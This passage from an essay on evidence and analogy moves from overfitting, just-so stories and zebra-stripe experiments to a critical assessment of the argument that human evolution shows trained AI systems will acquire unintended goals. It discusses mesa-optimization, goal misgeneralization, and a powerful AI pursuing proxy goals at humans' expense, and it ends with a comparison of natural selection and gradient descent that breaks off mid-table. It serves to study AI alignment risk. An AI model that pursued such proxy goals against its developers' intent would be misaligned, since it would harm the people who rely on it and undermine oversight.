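If $V$ was four times as probable as $P$ at the start, outcome 7 makes $P$ twice as probable as $V$. Outcome 3 would have made $V$ eighteen times as probable as $P$. If two independent runs both end in 7, the odds become 16 to 1 in favour of $P$.

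Outcome 7 is compatible with $V$, but it still counts against $V$ relative to a precise hypothesis that predicted 7, because $V$ made the other nine outcomes just as likely. A vague hypothesis gains support only when a precise one fails. $V$ may still be true, and if it is, nine runs in ten will favour it. Popper's falsification is the limiting case, in which a hypothesis puts all its probability on outcome 7 and any other outcome refutes it.

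### Fitting old facts and predicting new ones

Now suppose that a researcher sees outcome 7 first and then proposes that the process favours 7. Her hypothesis fits the observation as well as $P$ did, but if the outcome had been 3, she would have proposed that the process favours 3. What she held beforehand was only that there is some favoured number, which might have been any of the ten. On that view the probability of a 7 was

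$$0.1 \times 0.8 + 0.9 \times 0.022 = 0.1$$

This is the same as on $V$, so the observation doesn't support her claim that there is a favoured number. But it gives her a number to predict, so the next run can test the claim. She now gives a second 7 a probability of about 0.64, and seeing one would multiply her odds against $V$ by 6.4.

How much a fact supports a hypothesis depends on how many versions of the hypothesis were available, and whether the fact was already known matters only as a clue to that number. Philosophers call the fitting of known facts *accommodation*, and Dellsén (2025) notes in *An Epistemic Advantage of Accommodation* that early writers commonly distinguished it from prediction by time. Astronomers had known since 1859 that the point in Mercury's orbit closest to the sun moves slightly faster than Newton's theory allows. In 1915 Einstein derived the missing 43 arcseconds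 per century from equations that contained no number he could adjust to fit them, so the old fact supported his theory as well as a new one could have.

*State of the field* describes a hypothetical scientist who deceives her colleagues by presenting results she already had as predictions, and it quotes a philosopher who considered this as bad as fabricating data. One reason to object is that colleagues can rarely see how many versions of an explanation someone tried before finding one that fit, whereas a prediction made before the results shows them that there was only one.

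Hitchcock and Sober's *Prediction Versus Accommodation and the Risk of Overfitting* attributes the danger to *overfitting*, which means fitting the noise in a set of data along with the pattern. For example, suppose a quantity $y$ always equals $x$, and imperfect measurements at $x$ = 0, 1, 2 and 3 give 0.1, 0.9, 2.2 and 2.8. The best-fitting straight line misses the points by up to 0.23. A cubic curve, which has four adjustable numbers, goes through all four points. At $x = 4$, where the true value is 4, the line gives 3.85 and the cubic gives 1.5.

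They argue that accommodation is a faulty method only when researchers do nothing to guard against overfitting. Researchers can require each extra adjustable number to improve the fit by more than chance would, or they can set some of the data aside and test the finished hypothesis against it. A scientist who guards against overfitting and fits all her data may even do better than one who uses half of it to predict the other half, because fitting all the data gives her more to learn from.

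### Possible mechanisms and actual ones

The cubic curve describes the points but doesn't explain what produced them. Scientists often want a *mechanism*, which Peter Machamer, Lindley Darden and Carl Craver defined in 2000 as entities and activities organised so that they produce regular changes from a starting state to a finishing one. In a nerve cell, for instance, the entities include the membrane and charged atoms, and the activities include opening, closing and flowing. A *possible* mechanism would produce the phenomenon if it existed, and the *actual* mechanism is the one that does produce it.

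A model can make accurate predictions without showing that its proposed mechanism is real. In 1952 Alan Hodgkin and Andrew Huxley described how sodium flows into a squid's nerve fibre during an impulse and potassium then flows out. In their equations, the flow of potassium depended on the fourth power of a variable, as it would if four charged particles in the membrane all had to be in the right position at once. The equations predicted that an impulse would travel at 18.8 metres per second, and the measured speed was 21.2. But Hodgkin and Huxley warned that this success did not show that the particles existed, because quite different equations might have fitted equally well.

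Physiologists needed other experiments to find the parts. When they blocked the sodium current with pufferfish poison, the potassium current continued unchanged, so the two had separate routes. In 1980 they recorded the current through a single sodium channel, and about a decade later they found that a potassium channel consists of four matching pieces. Any of these experiments could have contradicted the proposed mechanism even while the equations still fit the impulse. A stated mechanism is therefore easier to test than a bare fit, because several separate experiments could each show that it is wrong.

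### Just-so stories

Explanations by natural selection are especially prone to this problem. In 1979, the biologists Stephen Jay Gould and Richard Lewontin argued that their colleagues divided an animal into separate traits, made up a use for each, and considered a trait explained once its use sounded plausible. They said that if one use turned out wrong, these biologists thought of another, and seldom asked whether the trait had a use at all. Gould had already called such explanations *just-so stories*, after Rudyard Kipling's tales for children, including one in which the zebra gets its stripes from standing in the shadows of trees.

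Gould and Lewontin compared some traits to the spandrels of St Mark's in Venice, the tapering triangles that form whenever a dome rests on round arches. Mosaics fill them so well that a visitor might mistakenly think the architect had planned the building around them.

Gould and Lewontin's best example was David Barash's experiment on bluebirds. Barash put a stuffed male near two nests while the resident male was away, once before the eggs were laid and twice afterwards. The returning males attacked the dummy, and to some extent their own mates, much more the first time than later. Barash explained this as an adaptation against raising another male's young, since a rival no longer threatens paternity once there are eggs. Gould and Lewontin pointed out that the males might have learned that the dummy was harmless. Showing males the dummy for the first time after laying would have distinguished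 between the two explanations. Other biologists repeated the experiment, with variations, on a related species and found no such behaviour.

Ernst Mayr replied in 1983. He agreed that many adaptive explanations were careless, but he defended the question "what is it for?" because physiologists had asked it and found the functions of organs once thought useless. He said that scientists in every field try a second explanation when the first fails. He also argued that because nobody can prove a trait arose by chance, biologists should examine its possible uses before concluding that it did. His defence justifies the search for uses but leaves open when to stop. If biologists respond to every failed explanation by looking for another use, no result can count against the claim that the trait has one.

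Evolutionary psychologists, who explain features of the human mind through natural selection, have answered the same charge. Timothy Ketelaar and Bruce Ellis argued in 2000 that researchers test specific hypotheses drawn from a broad theory such as inclusive fitness, rather than testing the theory directly, and that they should judge the theory by whether it keeps leading them to new facts.

Debra Lieberman, John Tooby and Leda Cosmides reported a good example of a testable mechanism in 2007. They reasoned that a child who has seen its mother nursing a newborn has excellent evidence that the baby is a sibling. A younger child can't have seen an older sibling as a newborn, so it must go by how long the two have lived together. Years of shared childhood should therefore predict aversion to sex with a sibling, and willingness to help one, in younger siblings but not in older ones who saw the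 nursing. Their data followed this pattern, which would be hard to guess without the hypothesis. The result supports the claim that people now use these cues. It is weaker evidence that selection shaped people to use them, because people could have come to use them for another reason.

### Why zebras have stripes

Biologists since Darwin have wondered why zebras have stripes, and most of their explanations began as stories without evidence. *The function of zebra stripes* (Caro, Izzo and colleagues, 2014) tested these explanations against each other. Wild members of the horse family differ greatly in their stripes: the three zebra species have them all over, the African wild ass has thin ones on its legs, and the Asian species have none. Each explanation therefore implies something about where the striped animals should live. The study compared stripes and living conditions across seven species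 and 20 subspecies, correcting for the resemblance between close relatives.

| Explanation | Animals should have more stripes where | Result for the 20 subspecies |
|---|---|---|
| camouflage among trees | there is more woodland | no link |
| confusing predators | lions, hyenas and other large hunters live | no link |
| keeping cool | temperatures rise highest | no link |
| recognising or attracting each other | they live in larger groups | no link |
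| deterring biting flies | tsetse flies or horseflies thrive | a link for all seven measures of striping |

The group had no direct counts of horseflies, so it used the number of consecutive months with the warmth and humidity that suit them. Stripes on the face, neck, flank, rump and legs correlated with this measure, as did the faint "shadow" stripes between the black ones. Belly stripes correlated with the range of the tsetse fly, and that link was by far the strongest.

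The comparison among whole species was less clear. Each of the three zebras shared more of its range with tsetse flies than any of the four unstriped species did, but the same was true of their overlap with lions. A factor unrelated to stripes would separate the two groups this cleanly by chance one time in 35. The zebras are also close relatives on a single continent, which makes a coincidence more likely. Among the subspecies, overlap with tsetse flies still separated the striped animals from the plain ones, but overlap with lions did not.

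There is also some risk of overfitting, because having several versions of a measure makes it easier to find one that fits. Striping on the face matched six months of good conditions for horseflies, striping on the flank matched eight, and striping on the rump matched nine, and the hypothesis doesn't explain the difference. But temperature also came in several versions, and none of them fit.

Hyenas, heat and flies often occur together, so a match between maps cannot show that flies are the cause, but an experiment can separate them. In *Benefits of zebra stripes* (2019), Caro, Argueta and colleagues watched horseflies around three captive zebras and nine horses at a stable in the west of England. Flies circled both at rates that did not differ significantly, but they landed on the horses 1.08 times a minute and on the zebras 0.26 times. The observers saw flies probe for blood 239 times in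 11 hours with the horses, and never in more than five hours with the zebras.

Zebras also differ from horses in smell and movement, so the group dressed seven horses in black, white and striped coats, one after another in random order, for half an hour each. Far fewer flies landed on the striped coat than on either plain one. The horses' heads, left bare as a control, showed no significant difference between coats. If the striped coat had kept flies away from the whole horse, for instance because of a scent in the cloth, fewer should have landed on the head too. Video recordings also showed that flies slowed down steadily as they came in to land on horses but did not slow down before reaching zebras, so stripes seem to act only at close range.

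The experiment was flawed because the coats were made of different fabrics and the people counting the flies knew what the group expected. Caro, Fogg and colleagues (2023), in *Why don't horseflies land on zebras?*, printed every pattern on the same cotton with the same average brightness. To find out how stripes work, they put the coats on ten horses and varied the contrast between light and dark stripes, on a scale where 0 is plain grey. Landings fell by about 1.2 per cent for every 0.01 increase in contrast. At the highest contrast, 0.86, this implies roughly a third as many landings as on plain grey.

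They also tested two proposed mechanisms on 16 other horses. The first was an optical illusion that makes a regular pattern seem to move the wrong way, like wagon wheels in a film. If this were the mechanism, an irregular pattern should not work. But flies landed on a plain grey coat 13 times as often as on a regular checkerboard and four times as often as on a randomly scrambled one, so the illusion can explain little of the effect. The second mechanism was that black surfaces reflect polarised light more strongly, which attracts horseflies. Large black triangles along the horse's back should then have drawn more flies than white ones, but the rates were similar. The group's remaining idea is that high contrast and thin stripes leave no large dark patch for a fly to aim at. This is still tentative because the coats with smaller patches differed in other ways too.

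The fly explanation has survived several tests that it could have failed, but biologists have not settled the matter. Ireland and Ruxton (2025), in *Zebra stripes*, checked the hypothesis against 18 features of zebras and their stripes and found that it fitted six poorly. The mane is striped even though flies do not threaten it, and some zebras have no stripes on the belly, where flies often bite. Other African grazers live among the same flies but have no stripes. Many diseases carried by horseflies are deadly to domestic horses but mild in zebras. Caro himself found that zebras in Tanzania seemed more bothered by flies than their neighbours were.

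Ireland and Ruxton lean towards their own idea, that stripes help other grazing animals to spot zebras and form mixed herds with them, which protects them all from lions. They judge that it fits, or may fit, all 18 features. But they knew the features beforehand, and they acknowledge that nobody has any direct evidence for the idea. For now it is a plausible story, even though it fits the features better than the hypothesis that has been tested. They suggest an experiment that could change this, which is to put zebras or dummy zebras in an enclosure and see whether grazing animals come to them more readily than to horses.

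### Four questions for an analogy

The standards for hypotheses in this section and the earlier standards for analogies combine into four questions:

1. Is a vertical relation stated? This is Hesse's question, and Bartha's demand for a prior association makes it explicit.
2. Do the known differences between source and target leave that relation intact? This comes from Bartha's condition that nothing should block the generalisation.
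3. Does the conclusion forbid anything? This is Popper's question.
4. Can an observation within reach tell the conclusion from its rivals? This is Sober's, and Mayo would add that the observation should probably turn out differently if the conclusion is false.

The coat experiments can serve as a test case because they provide an analogy from a horse in striped cloth in England (the source) to a wild zebra in Africa (the target). The analogy has a clear vertical relation in that contrasting stripes break up the dark areas that flies land on.

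The differences are more troubling. English horseflies have never had striped hosts, while African species that feed on zebras may have adapted to them. Cloth also differs from hair, and *Zebras of all stripes repel biting flies at close range* calls for more experiments that offer natural targets to wild flies. The few existing experiments have conflicting results. Ireland and Ruxton report that stable flies in Kenya preferred impala skins to zebra skins, but that when Caro drove through Tanzania with skins as lures, more tsetse flies landed on zebra than on wildebeest. The relation may therefore hold for some flies but not for tsetse, which had the strongest geographic link with stripes.

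The conclusion would be false if African horseflies settled on striped skin as readily as on plain skin. Researchers could test this by repeating the coat experiment where zebras live.

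## The argument from human evolution to the goals of AI systems

Horses and zebras are close relatives, so an experiment on one can reasonably suggest something about the other. Natural selection and AI training are much less alike, yet some people who study AI risk regard human evolution as the best evidence about what goals advanced AI systems will have.

### From illustration to evidence

Before the 1980s, biologists often modelled animals as if they were trying to maximise their inclusive genetic fitness, though few believed that animals' brains calculate it. In the late 1980s, Leda Cosmides and John Tooby instead described the mind as a set of specialised adaptations. Each responds to something that correlated with fitness in the past, such as food, mates or children, rather than to fitness itself.

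Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), popularised this view in two 2007 essays. *Adaptation-Executers, not Fitness-Maximizers* uses the example of taste, which suits a world of near-starvation, apples and roast rabbit but now has to deal with cheap chocolate. In *Thou Art Godshatter*, he imagines a fairy who cares only about how many copies a gene produces, and asks why she did not make creatures who care only about that too and would see no point in sex with birth control.

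*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) applied the idea to AI in more exact terms. It calls a system an *optimizer* if the system searches through possible plans or outputs for ones that score well on an internal criterion. A bottle cap keeps water in a bottle but isn't an optimizer, because its designer did the searching. Gradient descent is an optimizer because it searches for good parameters, and it might produce a network that is also an optimizer. In that case, programmers would write the *base objective* that training uses to select the network, but not the *mesa-objective* that the network uses to select its actions.

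"Risks from Learned Optimization" uses human evolution to illustrate how an AI system could come to pursue a goal that differs from its training objective. Most organisms, such as plants, only follow rules that selection has built into them. Humans also make plans, and a decision not to have children may show that the goals they plan for differ from the reproductive success that evolution selects for. In a footnote, the paper warns that the comparison would not survive intense scrutiny and offers it only as "an evocative analogy (and, to some extent, an existence proof)".

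In *AGI Ruin*, which MIRI published in 2022, Yudkowsky relied more heavily on the comparison, calling human evolution "our one data point" on what happens when an optimizer produces a general intelligence. He also gave a reason to expect the same result again. Training corrects a system's false beliefs because they lead to wrong predictions, but it doesn't correct a wrong goal that agrees with the loss function on the training examples, because the system can still score perfectly.

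His colleague Nate Soares made evolution the "central analogy" for his view that an AI's abilities will carry over to new situations better than its intended goals, perhaps quite suddenly. In *A central AI alignment problem* (2022), Soares wrote that our ape ancestors ate because they were hungry and had sex because it felt good. They couldn't reason about fitness. Humans can, but they didn't replace their appetites with calculations about fitness, and they invented condoms, which let them have sex without reproducing.

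Yudkowsky and Soares presented the argument to a wider public in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). One chapter, "You Don't Get What You Train For", uses evolution as a cautionary tale, according to AI Frontiers' *Summary of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"*. The economist Robin Hanson, in his review *If Anything Changes, All Value Dies?* (2025), paraphrases the argument as saying that knowing how a mind evolved tells people little about what it will want in other conditions, and that it would have been very hard to predict that humans would like ice cream, contraception or the calorie-free sweetener sucralose, or that peacocks would like enormous tails. Soares gave a shorter version on the podcast Clearer Thinking, saying that a taste for sugar and fat once led people to eat well, and then technology gave them Oreos and Doritos.

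### The premises

Written out in full, the argument runs as follows:

1. Natural selection favoured only one thing in our ancestors, inclusive genetic fitness.
2. It produced minds that want other things, such as sweetness, sex and company, which were proxies for fitness.
3. When conditions changed, these proxies came apart from fitness, and people kept pursuing the proxies.
4. Training an AI system is like natural selection in the ways that matter here.
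5. So trained systems will want things other than what their developers trained them for.

This need not be a loose analogy, because its defenders can state a vertical relation. A process that judges only by results cannot distinguish a goal from a proxy that gives the same results. Hubinger and colleagues illustrate this with an AI system that learns to find its way through mazes. Its reward is

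$$O_{\text{base}} = 1 \text{ if it reaches a door, and } 0 \text{ otherwise}$$

Every door in the training mazes happens to be red. If nothing else in them is red, a system with a different goal would earn exactly the same rewards:

$$O_{\text{alt}} = 1 \text{ if it reaches something red, and } 0 \text{ otherwise}$$

In a new maze with blue doors and other objects that are red, a system whose goal is to reach red things would skilfully navigate to those objects instead of the doors. This is *goal misgeneralization*, in which a trained system competently pursues a proxy in new situations even though the training signal was correct. Sweetness is the human counterpart of redness, since it accompanied calories until chemists made sweeteners with few or none.

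The relation does not determine which goal the system learns. Suppose that ten goals, including the intended one, fit the training equally well. If nothing else favours any of them, training will produce the intended goal 10 per cent of the time. But even with identical rewards, another factor, such as simplicity, may favour one goal. If it makes the intended goal 90 times as likely as each of the others, training will produce the intended goal about 91 per cent of the time. If it favours one of the rivals just as strongly, the figure falls to about 1 per cent.

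### Three conclusions

People draw conclusions of very different strength from the same five lines.

| Conclusion | What it needs |
|---|---|
| A trained system *can* end up with unintended goals. | One clear case of a similar gap, and no reason to think that AI training is immune |
| Developers should *expect* this to happen. | Also, that whatever broke the tie against fitness in humans has a counterpart in training |
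| It is *nearly certain* to happen and to produce goals that people would reject. | Also, that the tie-breaker hardly ever favours the intended goal, that the gap will be wide enough to matter, and that developers will not close it in time |

Even severe critics accept the first conclusion. *The Evolution Argument Sucks*, a 2026 essay, attacks nearly every step of the argument but grants that a selected mind's goals can differ from the criterion that selected it. According to the essay, this is about the most that anyone can derive from evolution. Hubinger and colleagues claimed no more than this when they spoke of an existence proof.

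The second conclusion depends heavily on the premise that training is like selection. One case of a gap, however clear, does not show how often gaps occur. Someone who expects them in AI needs a reason to think that the human case is typical, or an argument that does not rely on humans.

The human case provides very little support for the third conclusion. In *Humans aren't fitness maximizers*, also from 2022, Soares hopes everyone can agree that people regularly give up fitness for other things, but he calls it more controversial that the future would go badly if an AI cared about goodness only in the way people care about fitness. He supports the second claim by arguing that small mismatches grow when a powerful system pursues its goal to an extreme. An AI might invent its own counterpart of the condom, which would satisfy its version of friendliness without anything humans value in friendliness.

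That may be right, but no human has yet pursued anything to such an extreme, and human genes are now extremely common. The claim that the gap will become disastrous for those genes is a prediction about future technology, so it cannot be evidence for a similar prediction about AI.

### Was fitness the target?

The premise that selection favoured only fitness sounds like textbook biology, but critics object that fitness is a measure of selection rather than its target. Suppose that a breeder likes pale moths and lets more of them reproduce, so that a pale moth leaves four offspring on average and a dark one leaves three. The ratio of pale to dark then grows by a third in each generation. Starting from equal numbers, it reaches

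$$\left(\tfrac{4}{3}\right)^7 \approx 7.5$$

after seven generations, when 88 per cent of the moths are pale. The breeder is selecting for paleness. The numbers four and three measure how strongly she is doing so, and it would be odd to describe her as breeding moths for fitness. If birds do the selecting, the arithmetic is the same.

The traits that selection favours also change. When factory soot blackened English trees, dark peppered moths became common because birds overlooked them, and when the air cleared, pale moths became common again. Some bacteria gain an advantage by making a poison together with its antidote. Once all the survivors have the antidote, making the poison wastes energy, and bacteria that stop making it do better. Selection can also lower the average fitness of a population. If some bushes evolve trunks and shade their neighbours, trees replace the bushes, and then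 the trees shade one another and produce less fruit than the bushes did.

On this account, selection favoured a taste for sugar, sexual desire and love of children, and people still have all of them. A character in Zack Davis's dialogue *The Standard Analogy* (2024) similarly argues that if evolution selected humans only for fitness, then by the same standard we would have to say that a farmer breeds cows for fitness and not for milk.

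Defenders of the argument reply that the favoured traits don't change at random. Dark moths spread on sooty trees because they survived there and reproduced, so reproduction explains the changes in colour, not the other way round. Similarly, when a program learns the board game Go by playing against itself, a tactic earns rewards until the program's opponents learn to counter it, but training rewards winning throughout.

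Both descriptions fit the biology, and which one suits the analogy depends on the kind of training. A developer who rewards an outcome, such as software that passes its tests, wants good outcomes in new situations too. She is like someone who hoped for fitness and got a taste for sugar instead. A developer who rewards a type of behaviour, such as polite answers, is more like the moth breeder. The premise describes selection fairly when the comparison is with the first developer, but it makes the second developer's prospects look worse than the biology implies.

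### A process without goals

Evolution does not literally have goals. The biologist Douglas Futuyma describes natural selection as "nothing more than a statistical difference in reproductive rate" (Futuyma (2004), in *The Nature of Natural Selection*). People nevertheless often state the argument as if evolution had a "goal" that humans do not share.

The objection that evolution has no goals does little to weaken the argument, because gradient descent has no goals either. *The Evolution Argument Sucks* raises this objection and shows how to avoid it by comparing fitness with a loss function and leaving goals out. Soares agrees that evolution cannot want anything but is not reassured. He suggests that a powerful AI might likewise regard human wishes as too incoherent to count.

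AI training still differs from human evolution because the people who train AI systems have intentions, whereas presumably nobody intended anything by evolution. Hubinger and colleagues distinguish two gaps that can arise in AI training. The *outer* gap is between what the developers intend and the loss function they write, and the *inner* gap is between that loss function and the goal the system acquires. Evolution can therefore illustrate only the inner gap, not the problem of developers writing the wrong loss function.

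### Molecules or traits

Whether humans are a case of failure also depends on what counts as passing on genes. *A lot of people want kids*, in the book's online supplement, describes an imaginary treatment that replaces all the DNA in a person's cells with other molecular machinery. The treatment makes people immune to disease and lengthens their lives without changing their personalities. Yudkowsky and Soares expect that most parents would be delighted for their children to have it. They conclude that people care about children and family but not about their genes.

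*The Evolution Argument Sucks* replies that this confuses two meanings of "gene": a stretch of DNA, and a unit of heredity, whatever it is made of. Selection acts on genes in the second sense. An animal could easily make a few extra copies of its DNA in every cell. That would add a huge number of molecules but no descendants. Human red blood cells even discard their DNA. People who want to pass on some of their traits therefore want very nearly what selection favours.

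The essay is right about molecules, which weakens the thought experiment. If the treated children could pass on their parents' traits through the new machinery, heredity would continue in another material and the parents would lose nothing.

Yudkowsky and Soares also give evidence that does not depend on DNA. Sperm banks pay their donors, although donating is a very easy way for a man to have children who share his traits. If men cared mainly about passing on their traits, the donors would pay the banks. Most of history's tyrants had the power to have thousands of children but did not try to.

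*Humans aren't fitness maximizers* also asks readers, as a test, whether they would agree to die now if something then used their atoms to spread their genes as effectively as possible. A mind that cared only about fitness would accept. People's spoken answers are weak evidence, since saying yes might put off potential partners, but they can examine their reasons in private.

### Do people still want descendants?

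Most people want children, or at least a future with people like themselves in it. In a 2022 survey, only 22 per cent of respondents neither had children nor wanted any. *The Evolution Argument Sucks* concludes that humans are more or less aligned with propagating their genes.

Contraception is also less of a break with the past than the argument implies. People limited their families long before it existed, sometimes by killing or neglecting infants. Foragers, who have to carry small children between camps, have fewer children than farmers, who can put theirs to work. Modern couples who stop at one or two may be weighing children against other things much as their ancestors did.

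Defenders of the argument can accept all of this, because they claim that people's old desires now have different effects, not that people have acquired new ones. In many countries, people are having too few children to replace themselves.

The essay's boldest reply is that these other desires may have increased fitness. People who cared only about reproducing might never have built an industrial civilisation, and the human population might be much smaller today. One reader objected that nobody can define or measure what such people would have done, whereas anyone can count births. By that measure, the reader wrote, people do far better than chance but far worse than they could.

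The two sides disagree mainly about which standard to apply, and less about the facts. Humans are an extraordinary success by population. They fail almost completely by what they consciously aim at, since hardly anyone makes decisions by estimating fitness. They fall in between when the number of children they have is compared with the number they could have. Selection is still acting on humans, and birth control gives an advantage to inherited traits that make people want children, so the gap may narrow over many generations.

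The mixed result is enough to support the claim that a gap can occur. If an AI turned out the same way, it would do much of what its training rewarded, but less than it could, and it would also pursue several other things. Some developers might be satisfied with such a system if it had little power. Yudkowsky and Soares are concerned with a very powerful system, and they expect that if it cared about people only slightly, it would devote almost all its resources to something else.

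### One case, seen afterwards

Suppose, for the sake of argument, that humans are a clear failure. A single case still supports only limited conclusions. Let $p$ be the proportion of general intelligences that end up with goals other than the one that selection or training favoured, and suppose that every value of $p$ from 0 to 1 is equally likely beforehand. If humans are a random draw from this group and turn out to have other goals, the probability that the next case will too rises from 1/2 to

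$$\int_0^1 p \cdot 2p \, dp = \tfrac{2}{3}$$

The probability that $p$ is above 0.9 rises from 0.10 to $1 - 0.9^2 = 0.19$. One observation thus gives some support to the view that unintended goals are likely, but it falls far short of showing that they are almost certain.

Even this is generous, because humans are not a random draw. Everyone who discusses the case already knows how it turned out, and that knowledge shapes which comparisons they choose. People who expect AI to go wrong mention condoms and sucralose, while people who don't expect that mention parental love. Nobody wrote down beforehand which human desires would count as successes or failures. The researcher who saw outcome 7 and then proposed that the process favoured 7 had the same problem.

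Animal breeding offers more cases, in which people chose the target in advance. Both characters in *The Standard Analogy* appeal to it. The optimist points to loyal dogs and meaty livestock. The pessimist answers with two examples. Insects that researchers bred for small populations began eating one another's larvae instead of laying fewer eggs, and when breeders chose the hens that laid the most eggs in a shared coop, they got bullies that made their neighbours lay less. The optimist replies that a careful breeder could have foreseen the bullying, since attacking its neighbours is an easy way for a hen to outperform them. These examples suggest that the result depends heavily on exactly what people select for. But none of the animals has general intelligence, so a defender of the analogy with human evolution can still insist that humans are the only relevant case.

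Another defence is that the argument does not need evolution. A reader of *The Evolution Argument Sucks* stated the argument without it: if a process adjusts a complicated system until its loss is low, the low loss does not show how the system achieves it, so nobody can be confident about what the system will do in new conditions without studying it further. On this view, evolution illustrates the principle or is one piece of evidence for it.

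The sceptic's dilemma about the Thebans and the Phocians applies here too. If the abstract argument is sound, it applies to AI directly, and the example of evolution adds little more than vividness. If the argument is doubtful, one example gives it little support. The abstract argument also shows only that good results in training are not enough to justify confidence in a system's goals, which is a reason to examine the system. It does not show that the goals are probably wrong, and neither did the fact that ten goals fitted the same rewards.

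Yudkowsky argues that a mind could have endlessly many goals, but that there are only a few ways to be right about the world. The number of possible goals matters only if training has no strong tendency towards the intended one, which depends on how gradient descent works. Human evolution can help to show whether training has this tendency only if gradient descent selects among equally successful goals in a similar way to natural selection.

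Yudkowsky and Soares claim only a limited likeness between the two processes. In *Deep Differences Between AIs and Evolved Species*, another part of the book's online supplement, they list several differences and advise readers to use biological analogies with care. They use the likeness to argue that AI systems will acquire unintended goals, but argue that these goals will not include human friendship because of the differences. The two claims are compatible only if the differences that rule out friendship do not also change how well a trained system's goals match its training.

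## Whether natural selection and gradient descent share a mechanism

Natural selection and gradient descent both work by small improvements, and researchers have proved that under certain conditions these improvements point in the same direction on average. Such a proof is a better basis for an analogy than a list of similarities. But similar mathematics also describes plant breeding, Bayesian statistics and, roughly, how bacteria swim towards food, so the mathematics alone cannot make evolution a better guide to the goals of AI systems than any of these.

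### Two equations

In the 1970s the biologist Russell Lande worked out how selection changes a population's average traits. *Rapid evolution of quantitative traits* calls his equation the key theoretical tool for studying how traits evolve. It looks much like the rule for gradient descent:

$$\Delta \bar{z} = G\,\nabla \ln \bar{W} \qquad \text{(selection)}$$

$$\Delta \theta = -\eta\,\nabla L(\theta) \qquad \text{(gradient descent)}$$

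In Lande's equation, $\bar{z}$ is a list of average traits, such as the depth and width of the beaks in a population of finches, and $\Delta\bar{z}$ is the change in those averages over one generation. $\bar{W}$ is the population's average fitness. Each slope in $\nabla \ln \bar{W}$ is the proportional change in average fitness per unit increase in one trait's average. $G$ is a table of how much each trait varies, and how much the traits vary together, for genetic reasons. In the second equation, as before, $\theta$ stands for the parameters, $L$ for the loss and $\eta$ for the step size. This equation has a minus sign because training lowers the loss, whereas selection raises fitness.

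Suppose that finches with beaks one millimetre deeper than average leave 20 per cent more offspring, and that the genetic variance in beak depth is 0.5 square millimetres. The average depth then grows by 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.1 millimetres in a generation. If the birds did not differ genetically in beak depth, the average would not grow at all, however useful deep beaks were. Gradient descent has no such limit, because engineers choose the learning rate $\eta$ and it is the same for every parameter.

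$G$ can also change the direction of a step. Suppose that selection slightly favours narrow beaks as well, with a slope of −0.1, but that deep beaks tend to be wide because the same genes affect both:

$$\begin{pmatrix} 0.5 & 0.4 \\ 0.4 & 0.5 \end{pmatrix} \begin{pmatrix} 0.2 \\ -0.1 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 0.06 \\ 0.03 \end{pmatrix}$$

*Floral signals evolve in a predictable way under artificial and pollinator selection* separates a trait's direct response to selection from its indirect response through other traits. In the beak example, the direct response for width is −0.05 and the indirect response is +0.08, so beaks get wider even though selection favours narrow ones. According to *Selection and the direction of phenotypic evolution*, links with unmeasured traits are one reason wild populations often stay the same or change in the opposite direction from what biologists predicted.

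In nature, the slope of fitness arises because some animals leave more offspring than others, without anyone calculating it. *Geometric framework for biological evolution* (2026) derives Lande's equation by assuming that offspring resemble their parents on average and by taking the slopes at the population's average, with corrections where the fitness function is curved.

### Mutations that imitate gradient descent

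Lande's equation describes a population, whereas gradient descent adjusts one network. For a closer comparison, Whitelam, Selin and colleagues applied mutation and selection to the parameters of a single network in *Correspondence between neuroevolution and gradient descent* (2020). Their procedure changes every parameter by a small random number drawn from a normal distribution with mean zero and standard deviation $\sigma$. It then measures the loss again and either keeps or undoes the change.

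The simplest rule keeps a mutation only if it does not raise the loss. Take the model with one parameter $w$ that predicts $2w$ where the right answer is 6. At $w = 1$, small increases lower the loss and decreases raise it, so the rule keeps the increases and rejects the decreases. With $p(\epsilon)$ for the probability density of a mutation of size $\epsilon$, the average change per attempt is

$$\int_0^\infty \epsilon\, p(\epsilon)\, d\epsilon = \frac{\sigma}{\sqrt{2\pi}} \approx 0.4\,\sigma$$

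If $\sigma$ is 0.01, $w$ rises by about 0.004 per attempt and takes about 500 attempts to reach the best value, 3. Gradient descent also raises $w$, but unlike these steps, its steps get smaller as the slope flattens.

A more lenient rule makes the steps depend on the slope. It keeps every improvement, and it also keeps a mutation that raises the loss by $\Delta L$ with probability $e^{-\beta \Delta L}$, where a larger $\beta$ makes the rule stricter. For a very small mutation, $\Delta L$ is close to $L'(w)\,\epsilon$, the slope times the size of the mutation, and the probability is close to $1 - \beta L'(w)\,\epsilon$. If the slope is positive, decreases help and increases do harm, so the average change is

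$$\int_{-\infty}^0 \epsilon\, p(\epsilon)\, d\epsilon + \int_0^\infty \epsilon\,\bigl(1 - \beta L'(w)\,\epsilon\bigr)\, p(\epsilon)\, d\epsilon = -\frac{\beta\sigma^2}{2}\,L'(w)$$

If the rule kept every mutation, the increases and decreases would cancel, so the net change comes from the harmful mutations it rejects. A negative slope gives the same formula, which is gradient descent with a step size of $\beta\sigma^2/2$.

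The match holds only on average. At $w = 1$ the slope is −16, so with $\sigma = 0.001$ and $\beta = 1$ the average change is 0.000008. That is less than one per cent of a typical mutation, so a single run is mostly noise at first.

When there are many parameters, one mutation changes all of them, and the rule depends only on the combined effect. Parameters with steep slopes influence that effect most, so on average each parameter moves in proportion to its slope. Whitelam and colleagues checked this on a network with eight hidden layers and 7,489 parameters that learned to reproduce a sine wave. The average of 100 mutated networks was almost identical, parameter by parameter, to the network that gradient descent produced from the same starting point. They conclude that the two methods produce networks that generalise in the same way.

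That conclusion depends on mutations being small enough, and the noise grows with the size of the network. A mutation to 7,489 parameters moves the network about 87$\sigma$ in total, but under the strict rule only about 0.8$\sigma$ of a successful mutation is directly downhill. In a network with 405 billion parameters, the downhill part would be about 1/800,000 of the total distance.

Human evolution was a single run, not an average of many noisy runs, and such an average may not be a solution. Suppose the loss has two equally deep valleys, at −1 and 1, and gradient descent from a point between them ends at 1. If random mutation sends 40 per cent of the noisy runs to −1 and the rest to 1, their average is 0.2, which is on the hump between the valleys.

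### How much the match depends on

These mutated networks are still much simpler than a living population. A simple proof that selection, on average, takes gradient steps relies on six assumptions, and real selection violates all of them to some degree.

| The proof assumes that | In real selection |
|---|---|
| the fitness of a genome never changes | climate, predators and rivals change it |
| a genome is a list of continuous numbers | DNA is a string of four letters |
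| mutations are equally likely in every direction | some are much more common than others |
| mutations are vanishingly small | one changed letter can disable a protein |
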